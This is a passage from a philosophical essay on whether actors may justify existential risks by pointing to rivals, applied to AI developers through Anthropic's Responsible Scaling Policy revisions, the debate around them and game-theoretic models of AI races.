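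The same test applies to people who take existential risks. A laboratory that wants profit or glory can't justify itself by pointing to a rival that played no part in its decision, but a laboratory racing only to keep a reckless rival from succeeding first might be able to. Most actors presumably have both motives, but it is useful to ask whether they would stop if the rival dropped out. The Manhattan Project did not stop when Germany surrendered, so by the time of the Trinity test its leaders needed a different justification.

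An obvious difficulty is that someone whose life is at stake may not care why the safer of two laboratories goes ahead, as long as it does. Gardner's condition is a test of whether the people in charge have a defence for what they did, which isn't quite the same as whether the rest of the world should want them to do it.

Gardner's account also covers people who only help. Suppose I lend a burglar my tools, and he uses them to break into a house he could have entered without them. According to Gardner, English law treats me as an accomplice because my tools helped him, even though the burglary would have happened anyway. An engineer on a dangerous project is in a similar position. If her work contributes to a disaster, she has helped bring it about, even if the project could quickly have replaced her.

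Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, goes further, arguing that people can share responsibility for a disaster that none of them individually caused. Two workers at a chemical plant can prevent an explosion only if both press a button at the same moment. With no time to speak to each other, each decides not to press his button, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other wasn't going to press his button. Yet if that excused them both, nobody would be to blame for an explosion that happened only because two people neglected their duty. In a second version, one of the buttons is automatic and jams, and the only worker again decides not to press his. Sartorio thinks he is not responsible for the explosion, although he is still to blame for not trying to stop it.

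Sartorio argues that the two men's joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, though neither man's own failure did, and that each man is responsible for the joint failure. Gardner would not have accepted this, since he thought nobody could be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. But one can agree with Sartorio about who is to blame without settling what caused the explosion.

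Two rivals who are each ready to take the same existential risk are in a similar situation, because the world avoids the risk only if both hold back. Each can truthfully say that his restraint would have achieved nothing, but if Sartorio is right, neither can use the other's bad behaviour as an excuse. They arguably have a weaker defence than the two workers, who did nothing dangerous themselves. But her argument depends on both parties having behaved badly, and an actor who goes ahead because a rival would be more dangerous will deny behaving badly.

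### Who can complain if everyone is safer?

Suppose that Barney never misses, but will leave if he sees Adam shoot at Victor first. Adam has only an 80 percent chance of killing Victor. If Victor knew this, he would want Adam to shoot. On Unruh's account, Adam still has a reason not to fire, because he might well cause Victor's death. But this is a strange reason if Victor, the only person it protects, would rather Adam ignored it.

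The same may be true when the whole world is at risk. In the earlier example with risks of 4 and 5 percent and a *q* of 95 percent, going ahead seems to lower each person's risk from 4.75 percent to 4 percent. If the reason not to endanger people is that we owe it to them, and all of them would rather we went ahead, it is hard to see who has a complaint.

I think this objection succeeds against anyone who holds that causing harm is wrong whatever the alternative. But Unruh and Gardner don't hold that, and the objection also takes several things for granted.

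A step that lowers the total risk can still raise the risk to some people. If the first actor takes the step this year, when the rival would have needed another ten, a ninety-year-old woman faces a 4 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe that she would otherwise almost certainly not have lived to see. The first actor may also have a third option besides taking the step or leaving it to the rival. Williams admitted that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict what the agent can do. The villagers beg Jim to shoot because they can see that he has no other way to help them, but people threatened by two dangerous projects might prefer the first actor to spend its money on stopping the rival, or on warning them about both.

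Even if the action would make everyone safer, the people it affects haven't consented to it. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without permission wrongs him, even if the operation improves his chances. Doctors may presume consent when a patient is unconscious and can't wait. An actor might argue that humanity is in a similar condition, since nobody can consult eight billion people and some would always refuse, and that the rival hasn't asked for consent either. Both points are fair, and requiring everyone's agreement would forbid much of ordinary life. But an actor that could have told the public or other governments about the danger, but chose to keep it secret, is not like a doctor with an unconscious patient. Secrecy may sometimes be necessary to avoid helping the rival, but then the actor should not claim to know what people would have said.

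The actor is also judging its own case. The claim that everyone is safer depends on three estimates that the actor usually makes itself: how dangerous its own step is, how dangerous the rival's would be and how likely the rival is to act. An actor who wants to go ahead has a motive to err on all three in the direction that supports going ahead. If its own risk is really 5 percent and not 4, going ahead adds a quarter of a percentage point to the danger, or 20 million expected deaths, while the actor believes that it is saving lives. The villagers could judge the captain's offer for themselves, but the world's population has to trust a calculation by the people who want to take the risk. It has reason to object to that even if the calculation is right.

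Someone who refuses to act is also relying on a private judgement, and may be just as wrong. But they can usually reconsider unless the rival acts first, while an actor who goes ahead and causes an extinction cannot.

The remaining accusation is that refusing is selfish. A scientist might be sure that the estimates are right and still refuse to take part because she doesn't want to be the one who destroys the world. By her own reckoning, her refusal puts everyone in more danger. Critics could accuse her of a "possessive attitude" towards her own virtue, a phrase Williams took from Glover.

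Williams called this the charge of moral self-indulgence, and argued that it depends on a person's motive. A man who gives up everything because he loves Isolde is different from one who does it because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan. Similarly, the charge is fair if a scientist refuses because she enjoys being the sort of person who would refuse, but not if she refuses out of concern for the people whose lives would be at risk. Williams noticed that utilitarians can be guilty of the same thing if they care more about being benefactors than about the people they might benefit. People who take an existential risk because they see themselves as the only ones responsible enough to be trusted with it should perhaps worry about this at least as much as people who refuse.

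Clearing the scientist of self-indulgence doesn't show that her decision was right. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. If she were really in Jim's position, with no doubt about what would happen if she refused and with everyone at risk urging her to act, her refusal would be hard to defend. Williams thought such choices were possible, and he called it "a cop-out" to insist that giving in to a threat can never be relied on to work.

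But he also suggested that the more horrible an act is, the more certain its benefit has to be. This is stricter than the consequentialist's condition. With risks of 4 and 5 percent, a consequentialist would go ahead once *q* rose above 80 percent. Someone who followed Williams would want *q* to be well above that before taking a step that could kill everyone. The extra caution guards against bad estimates, but if *q* really is 95 percent and the other figures are sound, a person who holds out for more certainty leaves everyone with a higher chance of extinction.

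## The view that careful actors should take the risk before careless ones

The older chemist in Williams's story wanted George in the weapons laboratory because the other candidate's zeal alarmed him. Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) defend their work in much the same way. They expect somebody to build dangerous systems whatever they themselves do, and think humanity will be safer if the people most worried about the danger build them first. Unlike the older chemist, they usually also claim that a careful leading developer can make its rivals more careful.

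In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The email became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and several others founded later in 2015.

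In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and started Anthropic, saying that they wanted to put safety first. Two years later Anthropic argued that a company that thinks AI may be dangerous should still build it, because some of the worst problems might appear only in very capable systems, and researchers without access to such systems could not study them. Anthropic admitted that this kind of safety research could also lead to dangerous systems sooner.

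### From a promise to pause to version 3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the fullest worked example of this view. It covers what Anthropic calls catastrophic risks, the most severe harms AI might do, including existential ones.

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the company had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. It also promised to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to protect them.

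This promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how the exception widened. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

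METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, helped to devise this kind of policy and proposed a broader escape clause in 2023. The clause would let a developer keep scaling up its models if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way of preventing them, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits for every developer. This disclosure rule is the opposite of Sidgwick's advice, which was to keep quiet about such excuses even when they were sound.

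The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the promise to pause. It separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

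Anthropic's stated reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

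When it announced the change, Anthropic gave three reasons why the old structure would not have lasted. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And no company could meet the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND had said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

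Instead of the promise, version 3 requires a public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic thinks that AI developers are together creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because others would impose that risk anyway, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Version 3 keeps much of the openness METR asked for, but omits METR's condition that a developer first try every other way of preventing the danger.

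### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines models as highly capable if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

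| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
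| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

These rules follow the logic of the replacement argument quite closely. In the first row, the replacement probability *q* is low for the time being, so holding back reduces the risk. The second row is a promise to hold back provided others do too. In the last row, replacement is likely and the replacement is dangerous, and Anthropic leaves itself free to decide.

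The policy says Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which row it is in, so what it does when uncertain matters a great deal. Under the second version, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if another developer was passing a threshold or about to pass it, so it needed evidence that *q* was high. Under the third, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that *q* is low or that all its competitors are careful. Competitors keep their most advanced work secret, so Anthropic will usually be uncertain, and under the third version that uncertainty favours going ahead.

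Even when *q* is high, going ahead reduces the risk only if the first actor is sufficiently safer than the replacement. Anthropic has to discuss how it compares with its competitors, but it hasn't promised to stop if the comparison is unfavorable.

Anthropic has revised version 3 several times. In April 2026, after questions from readers, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which Anthropic (2026) said had been true all along. Another April revision allowed the Trust to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. By July the policy said the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table.

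The July version also clarified the threshold for highly capable models. Anthropic would not count a large AI speedup in research as the "dramatic acceleration" in its definition if other obstacles slowed research by just as much, leaving overall progress at its old pace. This is because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process. That aim is reasonable, but the promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so a stricter test may mean they take effect later.

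### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He denied that a voluntary pause had ever been the main aim. He had hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and help people agree about the risks.

His defence begins with the observation that a developer may be unable to show that a model's risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models would not help novices make biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that they would. Anthropic explained that the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this proved little,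 and laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before the trials ended.

A company that promises to pause as soon as it can't show that its models are safe will pause when few people see any danger. Karnofsky thought such a company would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. The safeguards it was waiting for might take years to build. By the time there was good evidence of danger, the company might have lost its credibility and fallen behind its rivals.

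Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done the company enormous damage with little benefit to the public, so there was pressure to find that no model had crossed it. He didn't think Anthropic had given in to this pressure, but he had felt it. The pressure is some evidence that the old promise worked, since nobody would have worried about crossing a threshold if they had expected the company to ignore it.

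Karnofsky believed that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore denied that the race to build powerful AI is a coordination problem in which every developer would like to slow down and is only waiting for the others. If he was right, a developer that held back to set an example would only give those companies a chance to catch up.

This doesn't quite establish Karnofsky's conclusion. A developer that would welcome a general halt might still speed up if a rival stopped alone, because it would gain the lead and have no assurance that anyone else would hold back. To establish that coordination is hopeless, Karnofsky would need to show that these companies would also reject a halt that bound everyone. Perhaps some would, but he didn't name them, and their response to a lone pause is weak evidence of how they would respond to a general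 one. He did say that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

Karnofsky accepted that a unilateral pause might be right one day, and not only because of its consequences. The decision would depend on the political situation, the evidence of danger and who would find that evidence convincing. He had written down the circumstances that he thought would call for a pause, but had not published them. He opposed promising to pause in those circumstances because he doubted that anyone could define them reliably in advance, and a badly drafted promise could force a company to do something that helped nobody.

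That is a good reason not to promise a pause at a fixed threshold, but it means outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is following a demanding private standard or has none that would ever make it stop. He also predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work in the summer of 2026, but only for weeks.

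### Promises that other people relied on

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. He also thought Anthropic should stop building larger models and campaign for a general pause, though not merely because of something it had written in a policy.

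Habryka complained that people had relied on the promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. In 2023 a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy.

After version 3 came out, Hubinger said he had been describing what the policy said, not promising that it would never change. The policy had always allowed for revisions. But the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would actually stop, and a clear condition doesn't settle that if the company can rewrite it before it applies. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and said this had shown poor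 judgement.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, suggested that Anthropic had benefited from this impression by using it to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to binding rules. Thomas agreed that it had played some part in recruitment. He said that Anthropic had hoped to make regulation more likely by showing that voluntary commitments could work.

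If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, this is a problem for the idea of putting careful actors in front. A company that claims to be careful needs talented staff, money and political goodwill to reach the front, and it gets some of these by promising what it will do there. Anyone who helped Anthropic because they expected it to stop at a certain point has lost that assurance, while Anthropic keeps the position they helped it reach.

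Williams and Freund were less troubled by the change. They disliked it at first, but noted that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional, and they had never thought a pause likely. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have encouraged it to understate the extra risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise and explain why, as it did.

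In their article, they did say that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a believable warning, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk too high and then defends the release will not get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the new Risk Reports.

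### Who decides what is politically possible?

Karnofsky treated the lack of political support for slowing AI down as a constraint that Anthropic had to work around. I.M.J. McInnis, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, objected that leading developers help cause that lack of support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had disparaged a pause in several essays. In McInnis's view, Amodei should tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, and Anthropic should be "screaming from the rooftops" if competition was forcing it to give up good safety measures. Mowshowitz added that a company that changes its plans because nobody supports a policy should have been calling for that policy all along.

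Williams and Freund made the similar but milder point that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, its own reasoning requires it to campaign harder than it had by early 2026, even allowing for the difficult political climate.

This seems to be the critics' best argument, because it doesn't require Anthropic to stop before anyone else does. Karnofsky's objections are all to pausing alone. A company can keep developing AI while asking governments to halt every developer, including itself, and Karnofsky thought the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. One company's support may not bring about regulation, but *q* depends partly on whether rivals face legal limits, so a developer that uses a high *q* as its excuse while doing little to lower it is partly responsible for *q* being high.

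### Can a careful actor keep up and stay careful?

Mowshowitz feared that pointing to worse competitors would become "a basically universal excuse to go forward" no matter how great the danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, the company would do as well or better. Mowshowitz answered that "reality does not grade on a curve", and that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival would be no comfort. He expected Anthropic to do considerably better than that, but because he hoped it would choose to, not because it had to.

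The formula for *r*, *s* and *q* shows how standards could slip. Suppose again that the careful actor's risk is 4 percent, the rival's is 5 percent and *q* is 95 percent. Going ahead reduces the total risk if the careful actor's risk is below 4.75 percent. An actor that looked only at this comparison could let its risk rise by almost a fifth, one shortcut at a time, and still truthfully claim at each stage that going ahead reduced the total risk. If its risk rose to match the rival's 5 percent, the claim would be false, but the actor might not notice, because nobody can measure these risks so exactly.

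Chris Painter of METR described a related worry to *Time* magazine. Under the old policy, reaching a certain capability could at least set off an alarm. Without such thresholds, he said, the danger might increase so gradually that no single moment would prompt anyone to stop.

In May 2025, the month it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, not from a few employees stealing it. That may well be correct, but a company under pressure to keep up will often have a plausible reason for lowering a requirement just before it has to meet it, and outsiders can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse.

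### What has to be true for the view to succeed

The case for putting careful actors in front depends on three claims:

1. The careful actor is safer than its rivals by a real margin, and stays that way under competition.
2. Being in front allows it to make the other actors safer, directly or through governments.
3. Its efforts do not speed up its rivals or make them more reckless by enough to cancel these benefits.

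The last two matter so much in AI because a rival may keep going after the careful developer has gone ahead. Suppose a careless developer will certainly proceed, with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one joins it with a 1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the total rises to nearly 6 percent. To bring it back to 5 percent, the careful developer's influence has to reduce the careless one's risk to about 4 percent, a cut of one fifth. If the competition first pushes the careless developer's risk up to 6 percent, the cut has to be about a third.

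Some evidence suggests that Anthropic takes more care than it otherwise would have. Karnofsky credited the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological or chemical weapons, since this required work from many departments with other priorities. Habryka was sceptical and guessed that a determined person could still get past the safeguards with about ten hours' work, although he admitted that he hadn't studied the question for long. Neither compared Anthropic with its rivals, as the first claim does. Anthropic says that some other companies now use similar defences, which supports the second claim but reduces Anthropic's advantage.

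The evidence of influence is stronger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union included the same ideas. But those laws mostly require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Karnofsky acknowledged that governments had come nowhere near requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in defined circumstances. It also isn't clear how much of this influence depended on building powerful models, because METR helped to invent the policies without building any. Influence can also weaken safety commitments, as it will if other companies copy the decision to drop the promise to pause.

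The third claim has the least support. Mowshowitz recalls that he and many others believed Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic may never have strictly promised this, but he says it knew people were making important decisions on that basis and didn't correct them. By early 2026, he considered its models clearly at the frontier. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and some of OpenAI's researchers then left to found a safer company, Anthropic. There are now three leading developers instead of the one that worried Altman, and each can point to the other two as a reason not to stop. Nobody knows how fast Google would have moved alone, so this doesn't prove that the newcomers made things worse, but it is what one would expect if they had.

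A careful leader could also speed up its rivals if they steal its models. Version 3 moved protection against state-backed hackers from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to achieve such protection within a couple of years without pausing or giving up most of the company's other work. But a government that steals a finished model benefits from the careful developer's research without having to adopt any of its safeguards. If Anthropic cannot stop state-backed hackers, staying ahead of a reckless state may mean building the system that the state ends up using.

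## The view that each actor must consider how all of them choose

When Altman wrote in 2015 that nobody could stop the development of AI, he was predicting what other people would do. Those people were making predictions too, and some were soon about OpenAI. An actor who uses the replacement argument treats a rival's choice as fixed and looks for the best response to it. But the rival may be going ahead only because it has reasoned the same way and expects the first actor to go ahead. Each is then relying on a prediction that the other could make false by holding back.

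### A game between two cautious actors

Suppose two developers care only about lowering the risk of catastrophe. Each must decide whether to pause or proceed with a dangerous technology without knowing the other's decision. The invented figures below give the total risk for each combination of choices. The risk is slightly lower when both proceed than when only one does, perhaps because each can expose the other's mistakes.

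| | Second developer pauses | Second developer proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer pauses** | 2% | 12% |
| **First developer proceeds** | 12% | 10% |

Let *p* be the chance that the other developer proceeds. In percentage points, the risk is then

if I pause: 2 + 10*p*

if I proceed: 12 − 2*p*

Pausing is better when *p* is below 5/6, or about 83 percent. A developer who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts *p* at 50 percent, should pause, since pausing gives a risk of 7 percent instead of 11. If *p* is 90 percent, proceeding is slightly better, with a risk of 10.2 percent instead of 11.

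The game has two stable outcomes, one where both developers pause and one where both proceed. In either case, neither developer can improve matters by changing its choice alone. If both proceed, one of them pausing would increase the risk, because one developer proceeding alone is more dangerous than two. Each can truthfully say that its decision lowered the risk from 12 percent to 10, but together they have raised it from 2 percent to 10, which adds 640 million expected deaths. Better information about each other would not have helped, since both predicted the other's choice correctly.

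These developers get stuck only because they choose in secret. If the first could pause openly before the second decided, the second would compare 2 percent with 12 percent and pause too.

The problem is worse if the developers also want to win. Suppose each would accept 12 extra percentage points of risk to be the only one with the technology. Proceeding alone then counts as 0 for that developer, while pausing alone still counts as 12. Each now does better by proceeding, whatever the other does, yet both would still prefer the 2 percent risk if both pause to the 10 percent risk if both proceed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

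According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who want their own side to race to artificial general intelligence see the situation this way. The paper rejects this picture, arguing that racing increases several kinds of risk, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The last point directly challenges the replacement argument, because an actor that uses the likelihood of others racing as an excuse to go ahead may be increasing that likelihood. Karnofsky denies that AI developers face a coordination problem, which amounts to saying that some of them would not want to pause even if everyone else did, in which case neither game describes them.

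### Acts that are harmless singly

If both developers proceed in the first game, the outcome is bad because of what they did, but neither could have improved it alone. Kagan (2011) wrote in *Do I Make a Difference?* that in such cases "consequentialism seems to fail even by its own lights", since it gives no grounds for condemning either act.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two gunmen shooting him at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made any difference. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. To solve this problem, he proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

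Parfit then had to say who belongs to the group. If both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, he would have survived, but Astaire played no part in the shooting. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

This rule excuses some people. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks him into drinking a fatal poison. Y can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that kills Parfit at once, a few minutes before the poison would have. Y does it, knowing that Parfit is about to die anyway. Y would not have killed Parfit if X had not poisoned him, so the group that harmed Parfit consists only of X, and Y acted rightly.

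A developer that proceeds only because a reckless rival has already started, and makes everyone safer by doing so, is in a position like Y's. Two developers are more like the gunmen if each proceeds because it expects the other to. So an actor that uses the replacement argument has to ask whether its rival would have stopped if the actor had never looked likely to go ahead.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, agrees that an act can be wrong without making a difference, but he attributes this to the act's own tendency to cause the harm and doubts that belonging to a set is what makes it wrong. Each gunman fired a bullet that could kill, and we would not count him as a member of the group if he had not. On this account, a developer bears some responsibility if its own system could have caused the catastrophe, even if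 a rival's system would have done so anyway.

Parfit later withdrew his solution. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that a group can act wrongly even though each member acts rightly, much as people who are weak individually may be strong together. Only individuals make decisions, he argued, so the practical question is always what each should do given what they have reason to expect. A gunman who didn't know about the other one deserves blame for attempted murder, and we can explain why without mentioning sets of acts.

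Parfit compared such problems to a landscape in which higher ground represents better outcomes. The two gunmen are in a flat valley. Neither can climb out alone, but neither makes things worse by trying. In other cases, people are on a low peak. If only one of them moves, things get worse, and they can reach a higher peak only by moving together.

In the weakest form of the replacement argument, the replacement is certain and just as dangerous, so the situation is a flat valley. Refusing alone does neither good nor harm, and refusing will succeed if the replacement also refuses. Parfit concluded that in a flat valley a consequentialist should aim for the better outcome if there is any chance that enough other people will. In the game above, two developers who both proceed are on a low peak, because a developer who pauses alone raises the risk from 10 percent to 12 percent. The right choice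 for each developer on a low peak depends on how likely the other is to pause.

Parfit thought that people could usually work this out. If one outcome is clearly best and everybody knows it, each person should expect the others to aim for it. Sometimes a slightly worse outcome is a better target because it is easier to identify. Suppose two rescuers who cannot communicate have three plans. They will save nine people if both choose the first, ten if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nobody if they choose differently. They should both choose the first, because it is the only one that stands out. Rivals in a race might likewise find it easier to converge on a crude rule, such as a complete halt, than on one of several subtler rules that would be slightly better.

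However, Parfit admitted that a "credible joker" could undermine this by persuading each person that the other would make the worse choice. He blamed the joker, not consequentialism. In a real race, an investor, a nervous intelligence analyst or a rival boasting about its progress might have the same effect, even without intending to deceive anyone.

### Regan's co-operative utilitarianism

Parfit's draft was partly a reply to Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), which Parfit had read in manuscript. Regan thought the fault did lie with the theory. In his best-known example, retold in the LessWrong post *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, Whiff and Poof can each push a button. The outcome is best if both push, worth six units if neither does, and worth nothing if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did. Both have therefore obeyed act-utilitarianism,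 the doctrine that people should perform whichever act has the best consequences, but together they have missed the best outcome.

Regan wanted a moral theory to be adaptable, meaning that however many people follow it, they produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Act-utilitarianism fails this test because of cases like Whiff and Poof. A rule of doing whatever would be best if everyone did it also fails, since it would require Whiff to push even when Poof is asleep. Regan offered a proof that an adaptable theory must specify how people should decide as well as which act they should choose.

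In his own theory, an agent first identifies the other people who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences. The agent then does their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given.

For two developers, this means that the first must find out whether its rival is also willing to co-operate. If it is, both should pause. If the rival will proceed regardless, the first developer should proceed as well, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 12 percent risk. Regan's theory therefore allows the replacement argument, but only after a serious attempt to discover whether the rival would co-operate.

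The first step is difficult because I am willing to co-operate if you are, and you are willing if I am, so each of us has to know whether the other is willing before we can be sure of our own willingness. A critic of an earlier version of the idea called it circular. Regan devoted two difficult chapters and an appendix to showing that it was not, though Parfit pointed out that Regan himself admitted the theory could not fully explain how co-operators find each other. Parfit thought that no theory would on the whole do better in such cases than act-utilitarianism, whose followers can predict each other's behaviour and respond sensibly. That may be true of two people who trust each other, but in an arms race the two sides' predictions about each other often cause the problem.

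### Models of a race

In all these examples, people choose between two acts. Developers in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random level of ability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

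Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

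*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives a number above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the winner less safe. So does a technology in which cutting corners matters more than skill, which is what a low *μ* represents.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability and when every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a case where *μ* is 1.

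| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. Teams without this information do neither. More teams generally increase the risk, but if ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce it, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

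In the model, the danger comes from how much teams mind losing, which the usual description of a race seems to leave out. When this factor, *e*, is 0, every team takes full precautions, however many teams there are. A developer that considers its rivals reckless or wicked will mind losing a great deal, so the belief that careful actors must win can itself make them less careful.

Later models differ on who suffers when something goes wrong. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams advance through many rounds, and those that ignore safety move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves. That may describe a company whose accident could bankrupt it, but not one whose accident could kill everybody. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the unsafe team is found out, in which case its safe competitor gets the whole market. Otherwise they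 share the market in proportion to their speed. If the unsafe team is three times as fast and isn't found out, the safe one gets only a quarter. If the chance of discovery is one in three, the safe team gets half the market on average, as much as it would get against another safe team, before counting the cost of its precautions.

The models' results on secrecy also seem to conflict. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when their capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues' finding seems to be the opposite, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. A team that knows a rival is close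 has a reason to cut back on safety and no way to reach an understanding with that rival. Firms that keep adjusting their speed could use the same knowledge to check that their rival is still holding back.

There is less disagreement about the effect of the number of competitors. According to the same paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

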